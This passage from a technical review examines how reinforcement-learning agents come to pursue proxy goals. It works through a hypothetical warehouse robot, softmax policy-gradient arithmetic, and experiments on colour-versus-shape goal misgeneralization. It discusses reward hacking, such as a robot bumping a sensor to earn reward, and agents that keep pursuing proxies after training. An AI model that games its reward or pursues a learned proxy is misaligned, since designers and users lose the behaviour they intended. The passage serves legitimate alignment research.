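The choice between the two columns of the earlier table matters more in regret-based training, because this training calculates regret from whatever reward it receives. If the robot could earn more by bumping the sensor than by delivering parcels, a robot that only delivered parcels would have high regret, and the adversary would keep sending it to warehouses where the sensor is easy to reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rule this out by assuming a reliable reward, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

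### Starting from a language model

A pretrained language model explores by sampling whole answers rather than random moves, and many of these answers are coherent strategies from the start. A trick that takes the robot three improbable moves might therefore appear in a single answer because the model has read about it. But reward can't reinforce a strategy that the model never samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reward solved more mathematics problems than their base versions when each had a few attempts, but that the base versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that reward mostly made existing answers more frequent and some rare ones rarer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that base models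 sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. It reports an advantage for training by reward at any number of attempts when only answers with correct reasoning are counted. Training can also miss a rare strategy if it samples too few answers. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses training in which the model gives a fixed number of answers to each question. With eight answers, a strategy that the model uses 1% of the time is missing from all of them about 92% of the time.

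*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* shows an extreme case of reward selecting among behaviours that a model already has. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to give a language model a mixture of policies. They then trained it by reward on questions with one of two formatting tags, and its performance on the same questions with the other tag fell to zero. They built the model to show this effect, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would produce the effect.

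### Counting visits and testing goals

Most of these experiments measure how well agents do in new conditions. To find out whether exploration determines which goal an agent learns, researchers would also have to count how often the agent reached distinguishing situations in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to this, because they recorded how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels and then tested the mouse on levels of that kind. But a program selected those levels, whereas the warehouse robot has to find such situations by itself.

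*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a useful example of how to test goals. Brown and Young put trained agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They repeated the test 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects. The results show what an agent prefers, which a single score would not. An equivalent test in the warehouse would put the parcel, the sensor and the depot in different places and record where the robot goes.

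The experiment would train three groups of robots: one that explores very little, one that explores a lot, and one that explores very little but sometimes starts a run in a distinguishing situation. The experimenters would match the number of distinguishing situations in the second and third groups and log the reward in each. If those two groups learned the same goal and the first group learned a different one, exploration would matter because it supplies distinguishing situations, much as a better dataset would. If the second group did better than the third, the robots would benefit from finding these situations themselves. Repeating the experiment with a sensor that fires when bumped should reverse the benefit, and more of the robots that explore a lot should head for the sensor.

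## What sparse and delayed rewards do to the choice between equivalent policies

An exploring agent may find several policies that earn the same reward. Which one it learns depends partly on how training strengthens each of them, and training on rewards does this differently from training on labels. Simple arithmetic can show much of the difference. There is much less evidence for the further claim that sparse rewards push agents towards proxies they encounter more often than the reward.

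### One label and one reward

Take an agent with a single decision to make. It keeps a score θ(a), known as a *logit*, for each action a, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b).

Training on labels with the usual loss raises the correct action's logit in proportion to 1 − π(a). Training by policy gradient changes the logit, on average, in proportion to

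π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the reward for the action and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start from this formula before they turn to longer tasks.

Suppose only one action earns a reward, which is 1, and the agent chooses that action 1% of the time. A label for that action would push its logit up by 0.99. The simplest policy gradient method gives the same push when the agent chooses the action, but that happens on average once in a hundred tries. The other 99 tries earn no reward and leave the policy unchanged. The expected push is therefore 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, a hundred times smaller than the push from a label.

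*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this difference on ImageNet, with the same kind of network that D'Amour and colleagues used. The network improved steadily when trained on labels. When it instead received a reward of 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise, it made no meaningful progress from its low starting success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image.

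### How the more common solution pulls ahead

Now suppose that two actions both earn a reward of 1. The agent chooses the first with probability 0.06 and the second with probability 0.03. A third action earns nothing and has the remaining 0.91. The average reward is 0.09, so the expected pushes are

0.06 × 0.91 = 0.0546 and 0.03 × 0.91 = 0.0273.

The first action gains twice as fast although it is no better, so its lead grows. If the training steps are very small, exp(−θ₂) − exp(−θ₁) stays constant, so we can calculate the odds later in training.

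| Chance of choosing either rewarded action | Odds of the first against the second |
|---|---|
| 9% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.3 to 1 |
| 99% | 28 to 1 |

If training went on for ever, the second action's probability would shrink towards zero.

Training on a labelled dataset has the opposite effect if half the examples recommend each action. The average pushes are then 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 and 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, so the rarer action catches up and the agent ends up choosing each action half the time, matching the dataset. Training by reward instead amplifies the agent's initial habits, which favours a proxy if the agent is more likely to find it by chance than the intended goal, and favours the intended goal otherwise.

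The calculation assumes a single state, a separate logit for each action and an exact average over infinitely many tries. A real agent learns from samples, and one time in three its first success will come from the rarer action. With a learning rate of 1, that success would put the rarer action ahead by 1.4 to 1. In a neural network, the actions also share weights, so strengthening one can strengthen or weaken another.

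Some training methods also add a bonus for *entropy*, which rewards the agent for varying its choices. Mei and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength τ, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the action's reward. Under this policy, two actions with equal rewards are equally likely, regardless of which the agent found first.

A higher starting probability can matter even when the solutions aren't quite equal. Mei and colleagues trained an agent to choose among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the agent started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The updates were exact, so sampling noise didn't cause the delay.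 They prove that exact policy gradient eventually finds the best action, but from the second starting point, an agent that stopped training after 1,000 updates would not have found it yet.

### What baselines and normalisation change

Practical methods rarely use the raw reward. Many subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, to reduce noise without changing the expected update for each action. Dividing by a measure of how much the rewards vary does change the expected update, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* for language models whose answers are either right or wrong.

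P is the total probability of a correct answer to a question. Plain policy gradient raises P. GRPO, which samples a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, raises roughly the arcsine of √P. A method that averages over only the correct answers raises roughly log P. In the example with two rewarded actions, where P is 0.09, these methods give the following expected pushes.

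| Training signal | Push on the first action | Push on the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| GRPO (idealised) | 0.191 | 0.095 |
| Average over correct answers (idealised) | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Labels, half for each action | 0.440 | 0.470 |

The first three differ in size, but all of them push the first action twice as hard as the second. Normalisation can therefore make up for a low success rate without removing the advantage of the more common solution. Averaging over correct answers gives the same expected push as a label when only one answer is correct, but when there are several, the reward doesn't determine how the agent should divide its choices among them.

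Normalisation changes how much each question counts. Plain policy gradient weights every question equally, while maximising log P, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly, weights each question by 1/P. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that approaches the 1/P weighting as the model samples more answers, and on ImageNet it closely matched training on labels. The same weighting might help when an agent learns the wrong goal. If a CoinRun agent touches displaced coins on only 1% of its attempts, those levels would count a hundred times as much as they do under plain policy gradient. But the agent would still have to touch a displaced coin occasionally, and the paper's experiments measured success rates, not which goals the models learned.

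Some evidence from larger models suggests that the starting policy strongly influences which solution training finds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) find that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends towards those closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. They measure closeness by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning also makes models forget less, and attributes this to the use of on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. Fine-tuning on answers that came approximately from the current model also substantially reduced forgetting. So this part of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning comes more from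 the source of the training examples than from the use of rewards.

The three-action agent fits this pattern only roughly. The closest policy that always earns the reward would keep the odds at 2 to 1, but policy gradient pushes them well beyond that.

### When the reward comes several moves later

When rewards are delayed, two solutions can earn different amounts during training even if they earn the same once the agent has mastered them. Suppose the warehouse has two hatches, and a delivery to either earns 1. At each step the robot moves in one of four directions, which it at first chooses at random. The route to hatch A takes three correct moves and the route to hatch B takes five. The two routes start in different directions, and any wrong move ends the run.

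After a correct first move towards A, the robot has a 1 in 16 chance of completing the delivery, so the expected return is 0.0625. After a correct first move towards B, it has a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.0039. The other two directions earn nothing, and the average is 0.0166. The expected pushes on the first move are therefore

towards A: 0.25 × (0.0625 − 0.0166) ≈ 0.0115

towards B: 0.25 × (0.0039 − 0.0166) ≈ −0.0032.

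Training makes the robot less likely to set off for B, because at its current skill level that route yields less reward than average. It may never become good enough at the route to B to learn that both routes can give the same reward. Discounting adds to the effect.

This gives "easy to learn" a different meaning from the one in the classifier literature, where it describes a rule that is easy to fit to existing examples. When an agent's reward is delayed, ease of learning also depends on how likely the starting policy is to complete the behaviour by accident. The robot would still learn to go to hatch A first even if A looked complicated and hatch B looked simple.

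### Sparse rewards and denser proxies

Langosco and colleagues suggested that an agent may learn a proxy partly because it encounters the proxy more often than the reward. Suppose the robot passes ten yellow floor markings on the way to each delivery. Reaching a marking earns no reward, so it isn't obvious how the frequency of markings could affect what the robot learns.

One answer is that the critic learns to give places near a marking a higher value, because once the robot has made some deliveries, being near a marking predicts reward. The actor then learns to favour moves that lead to those places. It gets this signal ten times per delivery, sometimes many steps before the reward. If the network represents "near a yellow marking" as one feature, the robot might learn to approach yellow markings in general.

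Frequency could also matter without a critic. A policy gradient method can reinforce every action in a successful run, including ten approaches to a marking and only one to the hatch. A network that treats those ten approaches as similar would strengthen a general tendency to approach markings. But the reward depends on the delivery, so a robot that approaches markings and never delivers a parcel earns nothing. This limits how far the tendency can grow, as long as training includes some runs in which approaching markings does not lead to a delivery.

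Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, offer a different reason to expect substitutes for the designer's goal. They distinguish the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from, and argue that the best reward need not resemble that measure. This matters most for agents with limited time or ability. A parcel robot that can plan only five steps ahead sees no difference between its possible moves when the delivery hatch is 15 steps away. It might deliver more parcels if it valued reaching the next floor marking than if it valued deliveries alone.

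This argument shows that a substitute can be useful, but not that ordinary training will produce one. In the experiments, a search outside the agent tried different reward functions and kept those that led to the most success. A robot trained on deliveries has no such search choosing its goals. Something inside the network would have to start acting as the substitute, and the argument doesn't explain how that would happen.

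The density argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Keys and Chests experiment did not vary how sparse the reward was, and its agent might equally have learned to pursue keys because they were scarce in training and every one was useful.

### How a lesson about one state affects the others

A proxy can become a general goal only if what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others. Some research on temporal-difference learning suggests that it often carries over less than one might expect. The method updates its estimates before a run ends, so its targets depend on its own unfinished estimates.

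Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure carry-over by comparing gradients, the directions in which two training examples would change the network's weights. Their measure of *interference* is the inner product

ρ = ∇J₁ · ∇J₂,

where J₁ and J₂ are the losses on the two examples. If ρ is positive, a small update on one example also reduces the loss on the other. If it is negative, the update makes the other worse. In a lookup table, ρ is zero for any two different states. (For comparisons between kinds of training, they mostly used the gradients of the network's outputs, which are more stable than those of the losses.)

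One comparison of agents with classifiers used a game made from two sets of small labelled images. The agent first sees only an 8 by 8 pixel window in the centre of an image. At each step it can move the window to reveal more of the image or guess which of ten classes the image belongs to. The game ends with a correct guess or after 20 steps. The classifiers saw whole images, as usual.

Among the classifiers, higher interference went with a larger generalization gap, with correlations above 0.9. The policy gradient agents showed the same pattern more weakly. For agents that learned values by temporal differences, the correlation was negative overall, but too weak to show a clear trend. When Bengio and colleagues looked at each training-set size separately, it was strongly negative where there was enough data. Low interference therefore seems to go with memorising in value-based agents but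 with good generalization in classifiers. However, networks that learned to predict numbers in two supervised tasks also showed weak negative correlations overall. Some of the difference may therefore come from predicting a number instead of a class, which has nothing to do with acting or rewards.

Their Atari experiments isolate temporal-difference learning better. They updated networks on single moments from recorded games played by a trained agent, then checked how each update changed the estimates for nearby moments. When the targets were fixed values from the trained agent, an update improved the estimates for moments up to about ten steps away. When the network learned from the same recordings using its own estimates as targets, the improvement was less than a tenth as large. In a further test, the gradients for neighbouring moments were more closely aligned when the targets relied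 more on rewards actually received.

A small example from Bengio and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose there are no rewards or discounting, and a network gives successive states the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each value is 1 lower than the next, so an update that raises every value improves them all. If the values are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large, but neighbouring values need to move in opposite directions. An update that moves them all the same way then corrects half of them and makes the others worse.

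### Jagged targets and table-like networks

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such conflicts might arise early in training. They split the error in a table of value estimates into patterns, each with a number λ that describes how it changes from one state to the next. If every estimate is wrong by the same amount, λ is 1. If the error flips sign at every step, λ is −1. After training for a time t, the share of each pattern that remains is

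exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

With γ = 0.99 and t = 1, 99% of the constant error remains but only 14% of the alternating error. Training towards the actual return would leave 37% of each. Temporal-difference learning therefore first learns the parts of the value function that change sharply from one state to the next. Neural networks trained on fixed targets tend instead to learn broad patterns before details. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting sharply changing targets early in training teaches a network to treat neighbouring states separately.

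They tested this with a measure called *update rank*. They updated a network on one state at a time and recorded in a matrix how much its predictions changed for the other states. If every update changes the predictions in much the same way, the matrix has a low rank. If each update affects only its own state, as in a lookup table, the rank is high. In Atari games with frequent rewards, value-based networks became more table-like as they trained, and ended up generalizing less between states than they had with random weights.

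One comparison of actors and critics on Procgen used only ten training levels per game. When the two had separate networks, the critic behaved more like a lookup table than the actor early in training in every game, though some actors later became more table-like than the critic. This fits the general view that policy gradient encourages more sharing between states than temporal-difference learning does.

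Lyle and colleagues also tried *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate a finished agent. The new network never trains on the agent's early, jagged targets. On Atari, the copies responded more consistently to small disturbances of the screen. On Procgen, copying a PPO agent's policy narrowed the generalization gap or left it about the same, and clearly improved scores on new levels in five games. Lyle and colleagues expected distillation to work only where the new levels resembled the training levels closely enough. A copy of the CoinRun agent would presumably still run past displaced coins, because the runs it learned from would contain no examples of anything else. In her thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle likewise attributes agents' tendency to memorise to the unstructured targets they train on early.

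### Memorising is not the same as pursuing a proxy

The agents in these results generalize badly, but their weak sharing of what they learn between states is, if anything, evidence against a broad proxy goal. To head competently for the depot from anywhere, a robot would have to apply what it had learned in some places to many others. With weak sharing, it is more likely to have memorised a value for each spot on its usual route, which would not help it choose what to do in an unfamiliar aisle.

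But value-based agents may still learn wrong goals. Lyle and colleagues measured sharing only between states the agents had already visited, and they used so few Procgen levels that we would expect a good deal of memorising anyway. Training on many levels may increase sharing even in a critic.

We can also learn little about sparse rewards from the evidence on table-like networks, because the strongest effects came from Atari games with *frequent* rewards. Networks that trained without any reward kept sharing updates between states, as the theory predicts, because their targets had no abrupt changes to learn. The warehouse robot starts in much the same condition, with targets close to zero until its first delivery. These experiments don't show what happens after that, which may depend on how suddenly values change near the hatch.

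Whether these results apply to a given system depends on how it was trained. The softmax calculations and the analysis by Davis and Recht don't involve a learned critic, so they are relevant to methods such as GRPO, which compares sampled answers instead of estimating values. The findings about jagged targets don't apply to such methods. PPO usually combines a policy gradient with a critic, and if the actor and critic share a network, the critic's training can affect what the actor learns. Part of the density argument also depends on having a critic. A policy can practise frequent approaches without one, but a landmark can't acquire a value of its own unless a critic assigns it.

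### Changing how rare the reward is and nothing else

Sparsity is hard to vary by itself. A longer route gives the robot less reward but also makes exploration harder, and extra rewards along the way change what the robot is rewarded for. One solution is to reward deliveries at random, so that each delivery earns a reward of 1/q with probability q and nothing otherwise. With q = 0.01, the robot would receive 100 about once in every 100 deliveries. Every policy's average reward would stay the same, but rewards would be rarer and noisier.

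The experimenters could train robots with q set to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, some with a critic and some without. Robots with rarer rewards would learn more slowly, so the experimenters should compare robots that have become equally good at delivering parcels. To separate the effect of delay from that of rarity, they could give another set of robots every reward 50 steps late, increasing the rewards to offset discounting.

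The yellow markings would always lead to the hatch in training, but in the test they would lead down an empty aisle while the robot's tray was empty and a parcel was in view. If the density argument is right, robots with rarer rewards should follow the markings more often, even from unfamiliar starting points. If rare rewards mainly cause memorising, those robots should get lost more often instead. If robots without a critic followed the markings as often as the others, the value a critic gives to landmarks could not be the main cause.

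## Whether the same features win, and whether early goals persist

Yellow floor markings might attract the warehouse robot because it passes so many of them, or because its network picks out yellow easily. Most research on which features networks pick out easily has used classifiers. If agents favoured the same features as classifiers, a designer could list the features that accompany the reward in training and guess which one the agent will pursue. Several experiments have tested agents on colour and shape, and their results conflict.

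### What makes a feature easy for a classifier

Much of the classifier research starts from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of their input when complicated ones would fit equally well. A related idea from 2021, *gradient starvation*, is that once one feature gets most of the labels right, a classifier has little error left from which to learn the others.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study of networks trained on data where two features predicted the label equally well. The networks typically came to represent whichever feature had been easier to read out of the untrained network with a linear rule. Because ease was measured before training, the claim that networks learn what is easy need not be circular.

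Hermann and colleagues' own experiments separate a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In one dataset, the intended feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. In images, a standard network likewise favoured the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the larger shape predicted the label less reliably. Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rises with a shortcut's correlation with the label, and that the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

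The classifier experiment closest to the agent studies is in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021). They trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label, then tested them on images where the cues indicated different labels. Colour was by far the strongest cue in three quite different kinds of network, and the preference varied little over ten random starts. When colour was no longer a cue, the networks used size instead. Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour has a shorter description than shape, and that many more settings of a network's weights therefore implement a colour rule than a shape rule.

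### Shape against texture

The best-known ranking of features comes from a test Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. They made images with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) then distinguished the shape information a network represents from the shape information that affects its decisions.

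Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the ranking in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the test images had texture across the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62% after shuffling. The ranking also varied with the subject matter, since models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture.

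*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections to the original test. The test reports only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their usual labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the test images and the texture in 21%. They also think that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for fine texture. So it is unclear what the classifiers' ranking is, let alone whether it carries over to agents. The ranking seems to depend on the images, the training recipe and the test.

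### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. This looks like the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in classifiers.

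In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to replicate the result and found that the game sometimes erases objects when it shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, the objects were only one to four pixels in size, which leaves little shape to recognise.

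A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the two objects disappear independently, and that an agent with no preference heads for whichever it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It would choose the gem in

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 65%

of mazes, where 0.4 is the chance of seeing only the gem, 0.4 of seeing both and 0.1 of seeing neither. The agent's 89% is well above that, so it probably did favour the gem, but less strongly than the figure suggests.

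Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with larger objects in pure colours, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When tested, most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The way images store colour explains this result, which would be odd if the agents were pursuing yellow. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one, and the reward is the same either way. An agent that uses the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while one that uses the green grid can detect both. With plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose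 between a red line and a green one. Those choices explained 56% of the variation (R²) in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes largely from an arbitrary choice of channel. But shape seems to have a role in their explanation too. The gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses that channel must be using something else to choose the line, and shape is the obvious candidate. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful, and tested them with a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are fully visible in the red channel, so agents that responded to shape should have chosen the line. About half pursued the gem instead, which doesn't fit this account, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say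 they can't explain it.

The random seed mattered much more for these maze agents than for Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. The seed can therefore change which object a capable agent pursues, whereas in D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers it changed how badly they failed.

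### Shape ahead of colour

Brown and Young found the opposite ranking. Their mazes have 8 by 8 squares, and each contains a goal with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. Their main analysis covers the resulting 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. They trained another 190 agents with an unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

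The 276 test pairings include a colour and two shapes that had never appeared on a goal. Nothing in training determines what an agent should do when it chooses between two such objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of these held-out pairings, excluding near-ties. So the agents' choices were mostly consistent, though this check, like the agents-and-devices test, measures only behaviour.

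Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature showed that shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the most influence and black the least. The agent trained on a red cross fit this pattern, strongly preferring crosses to red objects. But assuming that shape outweighs colour would have led to the wrong prediction of the proxy for the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds.

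Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results:

- **Size.** Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so its shape was easy to see. In Langosco and colleagues' larger mazes it was barely there.
- **Colours.** Brown and Young's red and blue each use a single channel, so neither partly matches the other as red matches yellow. Their black goals had the same colour as the maze walls, which made colour a poor way to find them and lowered its average influence.
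- **Fixed shapes.** Their crosses always had the same size and orientation, whereas Scimeca and colleagues' shapes could appear at many sizes and angles. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also used simple coloured shapes, notes that leaving out random rotations probably makes classification slightly easier.
- **Rewards.** Langosco and colleagues paid 10 for reaching the goal and charged nothing for steps. Brown and Young's charge for each step might favour whichever feature an agent can use from far away, but no experiment has isolated this.
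- **Architecture.** Brown and Young used a network with three convolutional layers, and the other two teams used a deeper one. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that depth could strengthen the pull of the most available feature.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify by shape rather than colour, citing papers from 2017 and 2018. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that chose the yellow gem also used convolutional networks, as did one of the classifiers that chose by colour.

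### What a second goal does to the first

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first goal after the reward changed. One agent first learned to reach a blue diamond, then a red cross. After the second stage it valued crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than in otherwise similar agents that never trained on them.

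The result was different when the two goals had a feature in common. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Red already led it to the new goal, so it learned little about the cross shape. Psychologists call this *blocking* in animals. If a tone already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that later appears with the tone.

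Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When two goals share a feature, agents often value the cross much less if it comes second in training than if it comes first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and trains those instead.

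1. A list φ of ten entries describes each object. The entries for its colour and its shape are 1, and the others are 0.
2. The ten numbers that change during training form a list w. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a fixed matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.
3. The probability that the agent pursues its goal g, rather than nothing, is Π = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), where v is the goal's value.
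4. Training raises the objective J = Π + τh(Π) in small steps. Here h is the entropy −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π), which is largest when Π is one half, and τ sets how much it counts.
5. For a second stage, training continues with the new goal from the w that the first stage produced.
6. In a test with objects a and b, the probabilities of reaching a, reaching b and reaching neither are proportional to e to the power of v_a, e to the power of v_b, and 1.

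S, τ and the starting value of w are the same for all agents. Together they contain 57 numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the observed choices.

If the maze contains no other object, the direction in which the objective rises fastest is

(1 − τv) Π(1 − Π) Sᵀφ,

where φ describes the goal. Two things follow. Each update changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ, and learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that is about 1.4, which corresponds to pursuing the goal about 81% of the time.

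This is enough to produce both persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, training on one doesn't affect the others, and all values start at zero. An agent trained on a red cross must raise the combined value of red and cross to 1.4, so each gets 0.7. If the agent already values red at 0.7 from an earlier goal, the combined value only has to rise by 0.7, so each feature gains 0.35.

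| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the cross has half the value it would have had without the earlier training, and the diamond keeps its value because no update applies to it. This simplified agent would prefer a red diamond (1.75) to the red cross it was last trained on (1.40). The last row would be the same in either training order, which fits the finding that order matters little when goals have nothing in common.

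The fitted matrix S adds the differences between features, giving the cross a strength of 8.9, the ring and plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Starting from zero, training on a red cross would give about two thirds of the goal's value to the cross, while training on a red diamond would give slightly more than half to red. The model therefore reproduces both the general rule and the exception.

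### How well the model fits

Brown and Young measured fit by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. They compared their model with one that ignores the order of the two stages and one that considers only the last stage. The middle column shows how well each model predicted the choices of two-stage agents after being fitted only to single-stage agents.

| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
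|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Fitting scores separately to each agent's own choices would reduce the loss over all agents to 0.092, so the full model achieves most of that reduction from the training history alone. The last column covers only the choice between the two objects. When reaching neither also counts as an outcome, the full model's accuracy is 87.7%. Both of these accuracies differ in kind from the 89.73% above, which came from predicting an agent's choices from its other choices.

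The last-stage model fits clearly worse, so an agent's earlier goals matter. The order of the goals matters much less, since ignoring it hardly changes the fit. One reason may be that order has a strong effect only when two goals share a feature. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 40 trained on goals that shared exactly one feature.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They argue that the large number of similar agents partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the outcome can depend on a single seed. The general patterns are probably reliable because they are based on many agents, but the results for individual agents might not be repeated in a second run. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This works for coloured shapes but might not for a goal such as delivering a parcel, which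 is worth nothing if either the parcel or the delivery is missing.

### Primacy bias and fine-tuning

Researchers had already found that early experience can have an outsized effect on what a reinforcement learning agent learns later, an effect called *primacy bias*. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with primacy bias and with *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn from new data. The pattern they found also resembles the way policy gradient favors the solution an agent finds first, although that happens within a single task.

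However, their agents don't seem to have lost the ability to learn. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but it recovered quickly. In some cases it didn't drop at all, because the agent already pursued objects with one of the new goal's features. The old preferences persisted because training didn't penalize them. For example, an agent that never meets a blue diamond in its second stage loses no reward by still preferring one. Razin and colleagues' linear controllers behaved similarly, since training never changed their response to directions the puck hadn't visited.

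If this is right, the remedy is to put the old goal into the new mazes without a reward. Including such an object in the model adds a term to the update that lowers the value of the object's features. Making the network better at learning wouldn't have this effect by itself.

Blocking should also occur when classifiers are fine-tuned. If a classifier already gets the new labels right by using colour, its errors are small and it learns little about shape. This is gradient starvation spread over two stages. Whether old preferences persist is harder to predict. In the language-model studies discussed earlier, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that old preferences might last longer in agents. But those studies measured lost skills, not preferences between features. Habits learned through supervised training can also persist, as the old card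 values did in Chu and colleagues' model.

### The same images, with labels and with rewards

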